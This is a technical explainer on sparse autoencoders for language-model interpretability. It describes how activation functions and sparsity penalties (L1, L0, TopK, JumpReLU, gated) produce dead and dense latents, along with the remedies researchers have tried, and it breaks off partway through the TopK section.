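# How activation functions affect dead and always-on latents in sparse autoencoders

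## Sparse autoencoders and how often their latents fire

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can understand. It learns a large set of directions, called its dictionary, and describes each input with only a few of them. Each direction belongs to a hidden unit, or latent, that switches on when the direction helps to rebuild the input. Some latents never switch on, while others switch on for a tenth, a third or even half of the text the model processes. How many latents end up at either extreme depends in good part on the SAE's activation function and the kind of sparsity pressure used with it in training.

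### Activations and the residual stream

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts what comes next. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is 768 entries long in GPT-2 small (an early OpenAI model) and several thousand in larger models. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result back to it. This running sum is called the residual stream. The numbers at any point in the model, whether in the residual stream or inside a layer, are called activations. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), which presents a public collection of SAEs for Google DeepMind's Gemma 2 models, describes the residual stream as the bottleneck through which earlier layers communicate with all later ones, which makes it an attractive place to study.

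Interpreting an activation vector one number at a time mostly fails. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small one-layer model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They favour superposition as the explanation, in which a network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, a particular mixture of many neurons. These directions overlap, and each neuron contributes to many of them.

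Undoing the mixture looks impossible at first. With 768 numbers and tens of thousands of candidate directions, endless combinations would reproduce the same vector. The problem becomes tractable only if few directions are active at once. So researchers look for a decomposition that is overcomplete, with more directions than the vector has entries, and also sparse:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

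Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation vector, $\mathbf{b}$ a constant offset, $\mathbf{d}_i$ the direction of latent $i$, and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ how strongly that latent is active. On any given token, nearly all the $f_i$ are zero. Older papers use "feature" for both the learned unit and the concept that the language model supposedly represents. Lieberum and colleagues use "latent" only for the learned unit, which avoids assuming that the two are the same.

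### What an SAE computes

An SAE finds the strengths in a single pass. Its encoder works in two steps, beginning with

$$\mathbf{z} = \mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}$$

and ending with $\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{z})$. Its decoder then turns the strengths back into a vector of the original length, the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$.

Each row of the encoder matrix $\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}$ is a direction that one latent detects. The encoder measures how far the input points along that direction and adds a bias to get the latent's pre-activation, its entry in $\mathbf{z}$. The activation function $\sigma$ turns the pre-activations into final values, most of them zero. The decoder multiplies each nonzero value by the matching column of its own matrix, $\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}$, then adds up the results and a bias, $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$. This is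 the sum in the earlier formula, with the columns as the directions $\mathbf{d}_i$ and the bias as the offset $\mathbf{b}$. The number of latents, $M$, is the SAE's width. Widths in Gemma Scope range from about 16,000 to about a million, and *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes an SAE with 16 million latents trained on GPT-4 activations.

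Training adjusts the weights to make a loss small. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, write its general form as

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The function $S$ penalizes the SAE for using many latents, and the sparsity coefficient $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty relative to the reconstruction error. At a fixed width, a sparser description is nearly always less accurate. The optional auxiliary term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ is commonly used to revive unused latents.

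The natural choice for $S$ is L0, the number of latents active on the token. L0 is hard to train on because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the count unchanged, so the gradient is usually zero. The older substitute is L1, the sum of the latents' activation values. L1 provides a useful gradient, but it penalizes how strongly latents fire as well as how many fire.

Five designs account for most of the literature, and they differ mainly in $\sigma$ and $S$:

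- A ReLU SAE sets negative pre-activations to zero, passes positive ones through unchanged, and relies on an L1 penalty for sparsity.
- A gated SAE has one encoder path that selects the active latents and another that estimates their strength, with the L1 penalty on the selecting path alone.
- A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations on each token and zeroes the rest, so it needs no sparsity penalty.
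- A BatchTopK SAE keeps the $b \times k$ largest values across a batch of $b$ tokens, which lets the number vary from token to token; after training, as *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) describes, one global threshold takes over from the ranking.
- A JumpReLU SAE zeroes every pre-activation below a threshold, learned separately for each latent, and trains under a penalty on L0 itself.

### Firing frequency, dead latents and dense latents

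A latent fires on a token when its value on that token is above zero. Its firing frequency, which many papers call its density, is the share of tokens on which it fires. Researchers measure it by running text through the model and counting how often the latent fires. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used 10,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about ten million tokens.

A dead latent is one that has stopped firing, which researchers usually test by checking its activity over a long run of tokens. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens. Rajamanoharan and colleagues count it as dead if it fires less than once per 10 million tokens, which is almost the same test at their sample size. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses windows of 10,000 training steps, or 10 to 50 million tokens. It also logs the share of latents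 that do not fire in a single batch, but treats this figure as noisy because latents for rare concepts often look dead over so few tokens.

The number of latents counted as dead depends on the length of the window. If a latent fires on a share $p$ of tokens, independently each time, the chance that it doesn't fire in $N$ tokens is about $e^{-pN}$. A latent that fires once in 10 million tokens therefore has a 37% chance of being counted as dead in a 10-million-token window. For a latent that fires once in a million tokens, the chance is about one in 22,000. Real text bunches related tokens together, so long gaps between firings are somewhat more likely than this formula predicts. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on artificial data, used a window of a million samples and found that some supposedly dead latents in BatchTopK SAEs still fired, but far too rarely to show up in a window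 of that length. A count of dead latents therefore includes some that fire very rarely, and counts from different windows are not strictly comparable.

A latent is called dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) uses this cut-off, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues use both this and a looser one of 1%. Dense latents are also called "high-frequency" or "always-on", though "always-on" is usually an exaggeration. Sun and colleagues give a typical range of 10% to 50%, and the densest latent that Gao and colleagues found in their GPT-2 small SAEs fires on roughly 40% of tokens.

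### Reading a frequency histogram

Papers usually show the frequencies of all latents as a histogram. The horizontal axis is logarithmic because frequencies range over seven orders of magnitude. On a linear axis with bars one percentage point wide, nearly every latent in a wide SAE would fall into the leftmost bar. On the log scale, each whole step to the left is a tenfold drop in frequency.

| Log₁₀ of frequency | Share of tokens | Firings in 10 million tokens | What sits there |
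|---|---|---|---|
| −7 | 0.00001% | 1 | The usual border of "dead" |
| −5 | 0.001% | 100 | Rare, specific latents |
| −3.4 | 0.04% | about 3,800 | The average latent at width 131,072 and mean L0 of 50 |
| −2 | 1% | 100,000 | The looser high-frequency cut-off |
| −1 | 10% | 1,000,000 | The border of "dense" |
| 0 | 100% | 10,000,000 | A latent active on every token |

In the TopK SAEs of Gao and colleagues, the histogram has a single hump that is roughly bell-shaped on the log axis. It thins out near −7, partly because their training procedure is designed to revive any latent that has not fired for 10 million tokens. Anthropic's interpretability team reported that in earlier, very wide ReLU SAEs, most latents ended up in a separate "ultralow density cluster" far to the left. These latents fired very rarely and had no obvious meaning. A second hump on the left is a warning sign, as is a tail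 or bump to the right of −1.

The log scale can mislead in two ways. A latent that never fired in the sample has a frequency of zero, which has no logarithm, so plots either omit such latents or stack them at the left edge. Also, the height of a bar shows how many latents it contains, which is a poor guide to how much they fire in total. Fifty latents at a log frequency of −1 make a barely visible bar, but together they fire as often as 50,000 latents at −4.

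### Why the frequencies add up to L0

Imagine a large table with a row for each token and a column for each latent, and a tick wherever a latent fires. The ticks in a row give that token's L0. The ticks in a column, divided by the number of rows, give that latent's firing frequency. Counting all the ticks by row or by column must yield the same total, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\,\|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\|_0 = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[f_i(\mathbf{x}) > 0] = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i$$

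where $p_i$ is the firing frequency of latent $i$ and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals one when the condition holds and zero otherwise. The mean L0 is the sum of the firing frequencies. The result holds exactly, for any activation function, and does not require latents to fire independently of one another. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, rely on the same fact one latent at a time when they compute a latent's frequency as its average L0 over a batch.

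In an SAE with 131,072 latents (a common width) and a mean L0 of 50, the latents' firing frequencies sum to 50. The average latent therefore fires on 50/131,072 of tokens (0.038%), or about one in 2,600. A latent that fires on 40% of tokens contributes 0.4 to the sum, about as much as a thousand average latents. The sum also limits the number of dense latents. Each fires on more than 10% of tokens, so there must be fewer than 500, and close to 500 would leave almost nothing for the other 130,000 latents.

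Real SAEs stay well below the cap. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that fewer than 0.06% of latents, or at most 78, were dense at this width. Even so, 78 latents that each fire on 30% of tokens would supply about 23 of the active latents on an average token, so a tiny fraction of the dictionary can account for much of the firing. If half the dictionary is dead and L0 stays at 50, the remaining latents must fire twice as often on average as they would if none were dead.

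The identity fixes the sum of the latents' frequencies but not its distribution among them, so a penalty on L0 alone doesn't limit the spread. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) compared SAEs at an L0 of 32 and found median frequencies of 0.24% for a gradient-based design, 0.43% for TopK, and 1.10% for SAEs trained end to end, with the language model's output as the target. The gradient-based SAEs had fewer latents with frequencies above 1% but more with frequencies above 10%.

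### What the extremes cost

Dead latents waste capacity. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a 34-million-latent dictionary for Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet had only about 12 million live latents. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die when they took no countermeasures, and reconstruction became substantially worse. Dead latents also waste compute, because the encoder computes a pre-activation for every latent on every token. They normally don't recover by themselves. A latent whose output is zero on every input receives no gradient, so ordinary training leaves its encoder weights unchanged.

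Latents can also die because of the activations an SAE is trained on. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained identical SAEs on different models and got almost no dead latents on GPT-2 but more than 70% on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structure. They attribute the difference to entries of the activation vector that are large and nearly constant. Suppose one entry is always around 1,000 while the others vary by about 1. A latent with a weight of +0.01 on that entry starts training with a constant +10 in its pre-activation and fires on every input, while a latent with a weight of −0.01 starts at −10 and never fires. Subtracting the average activation beforehand prevented this kind of death in every model they tested.

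Dense latents are more of a problem for interpretation than for computation. To find out what a model represents at some token, a person looks at the few dozen latents active there. A latent that fires on 40% of tokens is often among them, and it is often the one that nobody can explain. Gao and colleagues describe one that fires on about 20% of tokens. Its strongest activations fall on repetitive text such as series of dates or chapter numbers, but a random sample of its activations looks unrelated.

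Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind scored latents by having a language model write an explanation of each one and then estimate how strongly it fires on a set of unlabelled sequences. The scores tended to fall as firing frequency rose. They argue for weighting such scores by frequency, using the extreme case of an SAE in which most latents each detect one specific pair of words, while a small remainder, as many as the input has dimensions, reconstructs everything else. The average latent in this SAE would look very interpretable even though almost none of the reconstruction would be. Researchers still dispute whether dense latents in real SAEs are a similar by-product of training or represent signals that the language model carries on most tokens.

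## ReLU and gated autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty

The ReLU SAE is the oldest of the five designs. Its L1 penalty affects both ends of the frequency histogram, because it kills latents that seldom help the reconstruction and adds a large amount to the loss for latents that fire both often and strongly. The penalty also distorts activation values. The gated SAE corrects that distortion but keeps the penalty, so it is a useful comparison for the later designs that dropped L1.

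### How L1 shrinks activation values

Training a ReLU SAE means minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

with every decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ held at length one. Without that constraint, training could make the encoder's outputs ten times smaller and the decoder's directions ten times longer. This would cut the penalty by nine tenths and leave the reconstruction unchanged.

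Take one latent on one token, and hold the rest of the SAE fixed. Let $a$ be the activation value that would give the best reconstruction. If the latent takes the value $f$ instead, the part of the loss that depends on $f$ is

$$(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$$

and its minimum lies at $f = a - \lambda/2$, or at zero if $a$ is below $\lambda/2$. The slope of the penalty is $\lambda$ at every positive value, so L1 pushes a latent at 0.5 down exactly as hard as a latent at 50. With $\lambda = 2$, a latent that should be at 10 settles at 9, one that should be at 1.5 settles at 0.5, and one that should be at 0.8 doesn't fire at all. This is shrinkage. A real encoder can't choose the best value separately for every token, because each latent has one direction and one bias for all of them, but the pull is the same.

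Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, measure shrinkage with a ratio:

$$\gamma = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,[\hat{\mathbf{x}} \cdot \mathbf{x}]}$$

If every reconstruction were the input scaled down to 90% of its length, $\gamma$ would be 0.9. An SAE without shrinkage has $\gamma = 1$, even if its reconstructions are imperfect in other ways. The paper's ReLU SAEs, trained on a one-layer language model, had $\gamma$ below 1, and $\gamma$ fell as $\lambda$ rose.

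Gao and colleagues found the same bias with a different method. They kept the latents that a trained encoder activated on each token, held the decoder fixed, and searched for the activation values that minimized the reconstruction error. The values went up on average in ReLU SAEs but did not tend to go up in TopK SAEs, which have no L1 penalty.

### How L1 kills latents

The push that shrinks useful latents can also shut others down for good. On a single token, the gradient of the loss with respect to the pre-activation of latent $i$ is

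$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i} = \begin{cases} \lambda - 2\,\mathbf{d}_i \cdot (\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}) & \text{if } z_i > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } z_i \le 0 \end{cases}$$

Training moves $z_i$ against the gradient, so when the latent fires, its pre-activation rises only if the decoder direction matches enough of the remaining error to outweigh $\lambda$. If the direction is useless, the error term averages roughly zero, and L1 lowers the pre-activation nearly every time the latent fires. On tokens where the latent is silent, its pre-activation gets no gradient.

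The L1 penalty puts latents for rare concepts at a disadvantage. Suppose a latent could help on one token in 100,000 and each training batch has 4,096 tokens. Such a token appears in about one batch in 24. In the other 23, the latent can fire only by accident, and L1 pushes it down whenever it does. If the accidental firings outweigh the useful ones, the encoder's bias for that latent falls until the pre-activation is negative on every input, including those where the latent would have helped, and the latent is dead.

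### The ultralow density cluster

Some latents fire very rarely but are not completely dead, and these make up the ultralow density cluster seen in Anthropic's early, very wide SAEs. In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, Neel Nanda (2023) found that about 60% of the latents in his SAE belonged to this cluster, counting any latent that fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. In a comparable Anthropic SAE, the share was 7%, with another 4% dead. Nanda thought his simpler resampling method might explain the difference. Removing the cluster lowered his reconstruction score only from 92% to 91%.

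Strangely, 97.5% of these latents had an encoder direction with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the cluster's average, where 1 means that two directions are identical. Their decoder directions looked random. Nanda found the same shared encoder direction when he retrained from different random seeds, but he could not find a meaning for it.

The February 2024 *Circuits Updates*, a set of informal research notes from Anthropic's interpretability team, attributes the shared direction to a small number of neurons in the language model that are weakly active across the whole dataset. The SAEs subtracted the decoder's bias from each input before encoding it, which left these neurons with a steady nonzero value. Multiplying a steady value by a weight gives a constant, so a weight on one of these neurons works like an extra bias.

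When a latent with a useless decoder direction fires, gradient descent pushes its activation down. This lowers the latent's actual bias and moves its weights on the steady neurons so that their constant contribution becomes more negative. Its weights on all the other neurons shrink toward zero. Every useless latent goes through the same process, so their encoders converge on the same direction. Ordinary latents have similar weights on the steady neurons, but they also keep large weights on other neurons.

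On this account, the cluster is another result of L1 killing latents before they find a useful direction. The team presented this as a potential explanation and confirmed some of its implications on larger models. It also fits Anthropic's 2023 experiments, in which longer training killed more of the cluster outright. Counts of dead latents can therefore miss a large group that is effectively dead.

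### Resampling, ghost gradients and a reweighted penalty

The first remedy was to reinitialize dead latents during training. Anthropic's 2023 resampling procedure did this after 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 steps, for latents that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps, or about 100 million tokens. For each dead latent, it sampled one input, favouring inputs that the SAE reconstructed badly. This input, scaled to length one, became the latent's new decoder direction. The latent's new encoder vector had the same direction, with a fifth of the average length of living latents' encoder vectors. Its bias was set to zero, so that the new latent would fire only weakly and only on similar inputs.

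Resampling caused sudden spikes in the loss, and training diverged if latents were resampled too often. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues used resampling for both ReLU and gated SAEs, and found that it raised both L0 and reconstruction quality, which made settings hard to compare. They also found few patterns to explain which runs ended up with many dead latents. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for January 2024 reported that very large SAEs could easily have more than half their latents dead even with resampling.

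The same notes introduced ghost gradients, which give dead latents a training signal of their own. The method adds a term to the loss at each step:

1. Run the SAE normally and record the residual, the part of the input that the reconstruction missed.
2. Run it again with only the dead latents (those silent for two million tokens), replacing the ReLU with an exponential function.
3. Scale the output of the dead latents to half the length of the residual.
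4. Measure the squared error between this output and the residual.
5. Rescale that error to the size of the ordinary reconstruction loss and add it to the total.

The exponential is positive and has a positive slope everywhere, so even a latent with a very negative pre-activation gets a gradient. The scaling in step 3 keeps the dead latents' output smaller than the residual, so the gradient usually favours raising their pre-activations. The resulting SAEs had very few dead latents, often none, and did at least as well as resampled SAEs with the same number of live latents. The method used roughly twice the compute.

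In February Anthropic disclosed a bug that had marked every latent as dead at the start of training, so the ghost gradients had applied to all of them. Fixing the bug made the training loss worse. Ghost gradients helped a great deal on one-layer models, but early experiments on larger models showed little difference, and an outside replication found that they did worse than resampling. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) for March reported that several of the team's earlier improvements no longer brought meaningful gains after bug fixes and other changes to training. OpenAI's AuxK loss later revived the idea of having dead latents reconstruct the residual, this time in TopK SAEs.

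The third remedy changed the penalty itself. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) for April describe a training setup that lets decoder directions take any length and multiplies each latent's activation by that length:

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2$$

Scaling the encoder down and the decoder up no longer changes the penalty, so the length constraint is unnecessary. The team called this change its most important since 2023. Fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training, without resampling or ghost gradients, and widths of several million caused no problems.

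It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the penalty, because the team also initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, raised $\lambda$ gradually from zero over the first 5% of training, lowered the learning rate over the last 20%, and limited the size of gradients. The team said it had not tested every choice separately. Gao and colleagues found that initializing the encoder as the decoder's transpose was one of two measures important for preventing dead latents in TopK SAEs. The team using the L1 penalty still listed shrinkage as something to improve.

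A month later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) showed that the low death rate did not hold at every width. The paper used the reweighted penalty to train three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and applied the usual 10-million-token test for dead latents.

| Width | Share dead | Live latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1.0 million |
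| 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 11.7 million |

The last row is the source of the often-repeated figure of 12 million live latents. The third SAE was eight times as wide as the second but had only about four times as many live latents. Some of the latents counted as dead may have represented concepts too rare to appear in the sample. But even with fewer than 300 latents active per token, the average latent in a 34-million-latent SAE with no dead latents would fire up to 90 times in 10 million tokens. Rarity alone is therefore unlikely to explain why 65% of the latents were dead. Templeton and colleagues expected that better training could reduce this share.

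Anthropic's January *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a later recipe for SAEs that uses a JumpReLU activation and a small extra penalty on latents that do not fire. Unlike L1, which pushes activations toward zero, this penalty gives inactive latents a gradient toward firing, and the team found it "extremely helpful in reducing dead features". Its weight is only about three millionths because nearly all latents are inactive on any given token. The recipe also sets the initial biases so that about 10,000 latents fire on each input at the start of training, which the team considered important for avoiding dead latents.

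### What L1 charges a dense latent

L1 also bears on the other end of the histogram. Averaged over all tokens, the penalty on latent $i$ is

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[f_i(\mathbf{x})] = \lambda\, p_i\, \mu_i$$

where $p_i$ is its firing frequency and $\mu_i$ its mean activation value on the tokens where it fires. A penalty on L0 charges a flat fee for each firing, so its average is just $\lambda p_i$. Consider two latents that both fire on 30% of tokens, one strongly and one weakly:

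| Latent | Firing frequency | Mean value when active | Average L1 penalty | Average flat fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 30% | 10 | 3λ | 0.3λ |
| Weak | 30% | 1 | 0.3λ | 0.3λ |

An L1 penalty and a fixed penalty per activation both increase in proportion to how often a latent fires. L1 also increases with activation strength, so if two latents fire equally often but one fires ten times as strongly, its L1 penalty is ten times as large, while the fixed penalty is the same for both.

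Whether a latent survives also depends on how much error it removes. If its direction doesn't overlap with the others, a firing at strength 10 removes about 100 from the squared error, and a firing at strength 1 removes about 1. The strong latent has an advantage under either penalty, but a much larger one under a flat penalty per firing. It then removes a hundred times as much error for the same penalty, whereas under L1 its penalty is ten times as large.

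L1 also discourages latents that carry a large constant. If a latent is active on every token with values between 18 and 22, the decoder's bias, which isn't penalized, could supply a constant 18 along the same direction, leaving the latent to cover a range from 0 to 4. This would cut the latent's average L1 penalty from about 20λ to about 2λ. A fixed penalty per active latent would hardly change, because the latent would still fire on nearly every token. L1 can therefore make a latent weaker without making it fire less often.

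The closest thing to an experimental test is an attempt to fix shrinkage, which Anthropic reported in February 2024. The team replaced L1 with the penalty

$$\frac{A}{B}\tanh(B f_i)$$

where $A$ and $B$ are adjustable constants. Near zero this has the same constant slope as L1, so it discourages marginal firings just as much. For large activations it levels off at $A/B$, so a strong latent costs the same whether it fires at 10 or at 50. That is close to a flat fee.

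These SAEs had a better trade-off between L0 and reconstruction quality than SAEs trained with L1, often by a wide margin, but they were much harder to interpret. The team traced this to a far larger number of high-frequency latents. The densest fired on more than 10% of tokens, considerably more often than the densest latents under L1. Varying both constants over a wide range did not help, and neither did several small changes to the architecture.

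One theory the team considered is that L1 holds down dense latents because it penalizes strong activations. In the simplest version of that theory, only the total downward push matters, so a strong enough tanh penalty should also remove the dense latents, but it didn't. A possible reason, suggested by the comparison in the table, is that raising a flat penalty first eliminates the firings that contribute least to reconstruction, and a strong dense latent contributes a great deal each time it fires. The team said it had no solid theoretical understanding of the link.

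### Separating selection from strength

In a ReLU encoder, a single bias determines both when a latent fires and how strongly. Suppose a latent's pre-activation is near 5 when its concept is present and varies between −1 and 1 when it is absent. The ReLU lets the positive half of that noise through, so the latent fires weakly on many irrelevant tokens. Lowering the bias by 1 removes these false firings but also reduces the correct activations from about 5 to about 4.

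These weak firings raise a latent's measured frequency but add little to the reconstruction. Gao and colleagues found that training a ReLU SAE with a light L1 penalty and then setting the small activations to zero was sometimes more efficient than reaching the same L0 with a heavier penalty.

The gated SAE gives the two jobs to separate paths. The gate path computes $\boldsymbol{\pi}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{W}_{\text{gate}}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{gate}}$ and decides which latents are active. The magnitude path computes $\mathbf{m}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{W}_{\text{mag}}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{mag}}$ and sets their values. The output for each latent is

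$$\tilde{f}_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{1}[\pi_i(\mathbf{x}) > 0]\;\text{ReLU}(m_i(\mathbf{x}))$$

The gate is a step function, so no gradient passes through it. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues therefore train it with two extra terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}(\tilde{\mathbf{f}})\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|\text{ReLU}(\boldsymbol{\pi})\|_1 + \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{frozen}}(\text{ReLU}(\boldsymbol{\pi}))\|_2^2$$

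The first term is the reconstruction error. The second applies an L1 penalty to only the positive gate pre-activations. On its own, this penalty would push every gate shut, so the third term penalizes the error of an auxiliary reconstruction made from the same gate values. That reconstruction suffers from shrinkage, like any trained under L1, but it uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so its errors can't affect the dictionary. Running the decoder twice means each training update takes about 50% more compute.

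The separation worked as intended, with $\gamma$ at about 1 on both a one-layer model and the open model Pythia-2.8B. At many of the tested sites, gated SAEs needed half as many active latents as ReLU SAEs for the same reconstruction quality, even though the ReLU SAEs were 50% wider to equalize training compute.

Correcting shrinkage accounts for only a small part of this gain. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues froze the directions of a trained ReLU SAE and learned a new scale and bias for each latent's value. This removed the shrinkage, but most of the gap to the gated SAE remained. Gao and colleagues likewise found that correcting the activation values closed only part of the gap between ReLU and TopK. Training with an L1 penalty evidently leads to worse directions as well as smaller values.

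Gating does not remove L1's other effects. A latent whose gate pre-activation is negative on every input gets zero gradient from all three loss terms, so it dies just as it would in a ReLU SAE. A strong dense latent also still incurs a large L1 penalty. The magnitude path could in principle produce large values from tiny gate values, but the auxiliary term pushes the gate values to be large enough to reconstruct the input, and L1 applies to those gate values.

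In their JumpReLU paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained gated SAEs with 131,072 latents on Gemma 2 9B. With the original loss, about 40% of latents were dead at layer 20, despite resampling. A second version, which used Anthropic's decoder-norm-weighted penalty in the gate, avoided dead latents without resampling and achieved a similar trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. This version also let the auxiliary term update the decoder, and its decoder directions started at a length of 0.1 and could grow or shrink. The separate effect of the reweighted penalty is unknown because both this version and Anthropic's own ReLU SAEs combined it with other changes.

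### Why a gated SAE is a JumpReLU SAE

Two separate encoder matrices would increase the total number of parameters by half. To avoid this, the gated SAE makes each latent's two encoder directions identical except for length:

$$\mathbf{w}_{\text{mag}} = \rho\,\mathbf{w}_{\text{gate}}, \qquad \rho > 0$$

where $\rho$ is a learned scale, one for each latent. This costs only two extra parameters per latent compared with a ReLU SAE. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues also tried fully separate encoders and found them slightly worse.

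With tied weights the two paths collapse into one. Leave out the subtraction of the decoder's bias for simplicity, and let $z = \mathbf{w}_{\text{mag}} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_{\text{mag}}$ be the pre-activation of the magnitude path. The gate opens when $\mathbf{w}_{\text{gate}} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_{\text{gate}} > 0$. Multiplying both sides by $\rho$ turns this into $\mathbf{w}_{\text{mag}} \cdot \mathbf{x} > -\rho\, b_{\text{gate}}$, and adding $b_{\text{mag}}$ to both sides gives

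$$z > \theta, \qquad \theta = b_{\text{mag}} - \rho\, b_{\text{gate}}$$

So the latent outputs $z$ when $z$ exceeds the threshold $\theta$ and zero otherwise, which is the JumpReLU function. If $\theta$ is negative, the function is an ordinary ReLU. For example, with $\rho = 2$, $b_{\text{gate}} = -3$ and $b_{\text{mag}} = 1$, the threshold is 7. An input with $\mathbf{w}_{\text{gate}} \cdot \mathbf{x} = 4$ opens the gate and gives an output of 9. An input with $\mathbf{w}_{\text{gate}} \cdot \mathbf{x} = 2.5$ gives $z = 6$, which is below the threshold, so the gate stays closed and the output is zero.

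The conversion also works in reverse. A JumpReLU latent with threshold $\theta$ has the same output on every input as a gated latent with $\rho = 1$ and $b_{\text{gate}} = b_{\text{mag}} - \theta$. The two designs can therefore represent the same dictionaries, including those with dense latents.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues found more latents firing on over 10% of tokens in JumpReLU SAEs than in gated ones. The shape of the activation function can't explain this difference, so the cause must lie in training. The obvious candidate is the penalty, since JumpReLU SAEs penalize L0 directly and gated SAEs use L1. But gated SAEs also have an auxiliary reconstruction term that JumpReLU SAEs lack, and JumpReLU SAEs learn their thresholds through a substitute gradient.

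A direct test would be to replace the L0 penalty in a JumpReLU SAE with L1 and change nothing else. When a reader asked about this in an online forum, the JumpReLU team replied that the swap gave a worse trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. They guessed, but had not checked, that it would also remove the dense latents, because they regard gated SAEs as approximately JumpReLU SAEs with an L1 loss. The tanh experiment supports this guess, because dense latents multiplied when the penalty stopped growing with activation strength.

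Rajamanoharan and colleagues think it plausible that gated SAEs are already close to the best trade-off that an SAE without dense latents can reach. If so, a JumpReLU SAE modified to avoid dense latents would lose much of its advantage in reconstruction.

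## TopK: a fixed number of active latents per token

A TopK SAE needs no sparsity penalty, so it avoids both shrinkage and the constant downward pressure on activations that kills latents under L1. Many latents still die, because a latent fires only when its pre-activation is among the k largest for that token.

### The rule

Makhzani and Frey introduced the rule in *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013), and Gao and colleagues applied it to language models at scale. The encoder computes

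$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \text{TopK}\big(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}})\big)$$

and training minimizes the reconstruction error alone. Take an SAE with four latents and $k = 2$:

| Latent | Pre-activation | Value after ReLU | Value after TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| B | −0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| D | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0 |

D's pre-activation of 1.7 is positive, so D would fire in a ReLU SAE, but here it ranks third and outputs zero. On another token, where A, B and C have pre-activations of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4, D would rank first with the same 1.7. TopK therefore acts like a threshold that changes from token to token. Any threshold between 1.7 and 2.2 gives the same result as TopK on the first token, and any threshold between 0.4 and 0.9 does so on the second.

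The code that Gao and colleagues released also sets negative values to zero, but this rarely has any effect because the $k$ largest pre-activations are almost always positive. So L0 is $k$ on practically every token, and the latents' firing frequencies add up to $k$. A researcher can choose L0 in advance, whereas reaching a chosen L0 with an L1 penalty requires several training runs with different values of $\lambda$.

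### Death by competition

The gradient for a latent's pre-activation is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i} = \begin{cases} -2\,\mathbf{d}_i \cdot (\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}) & \text{if } z_i \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

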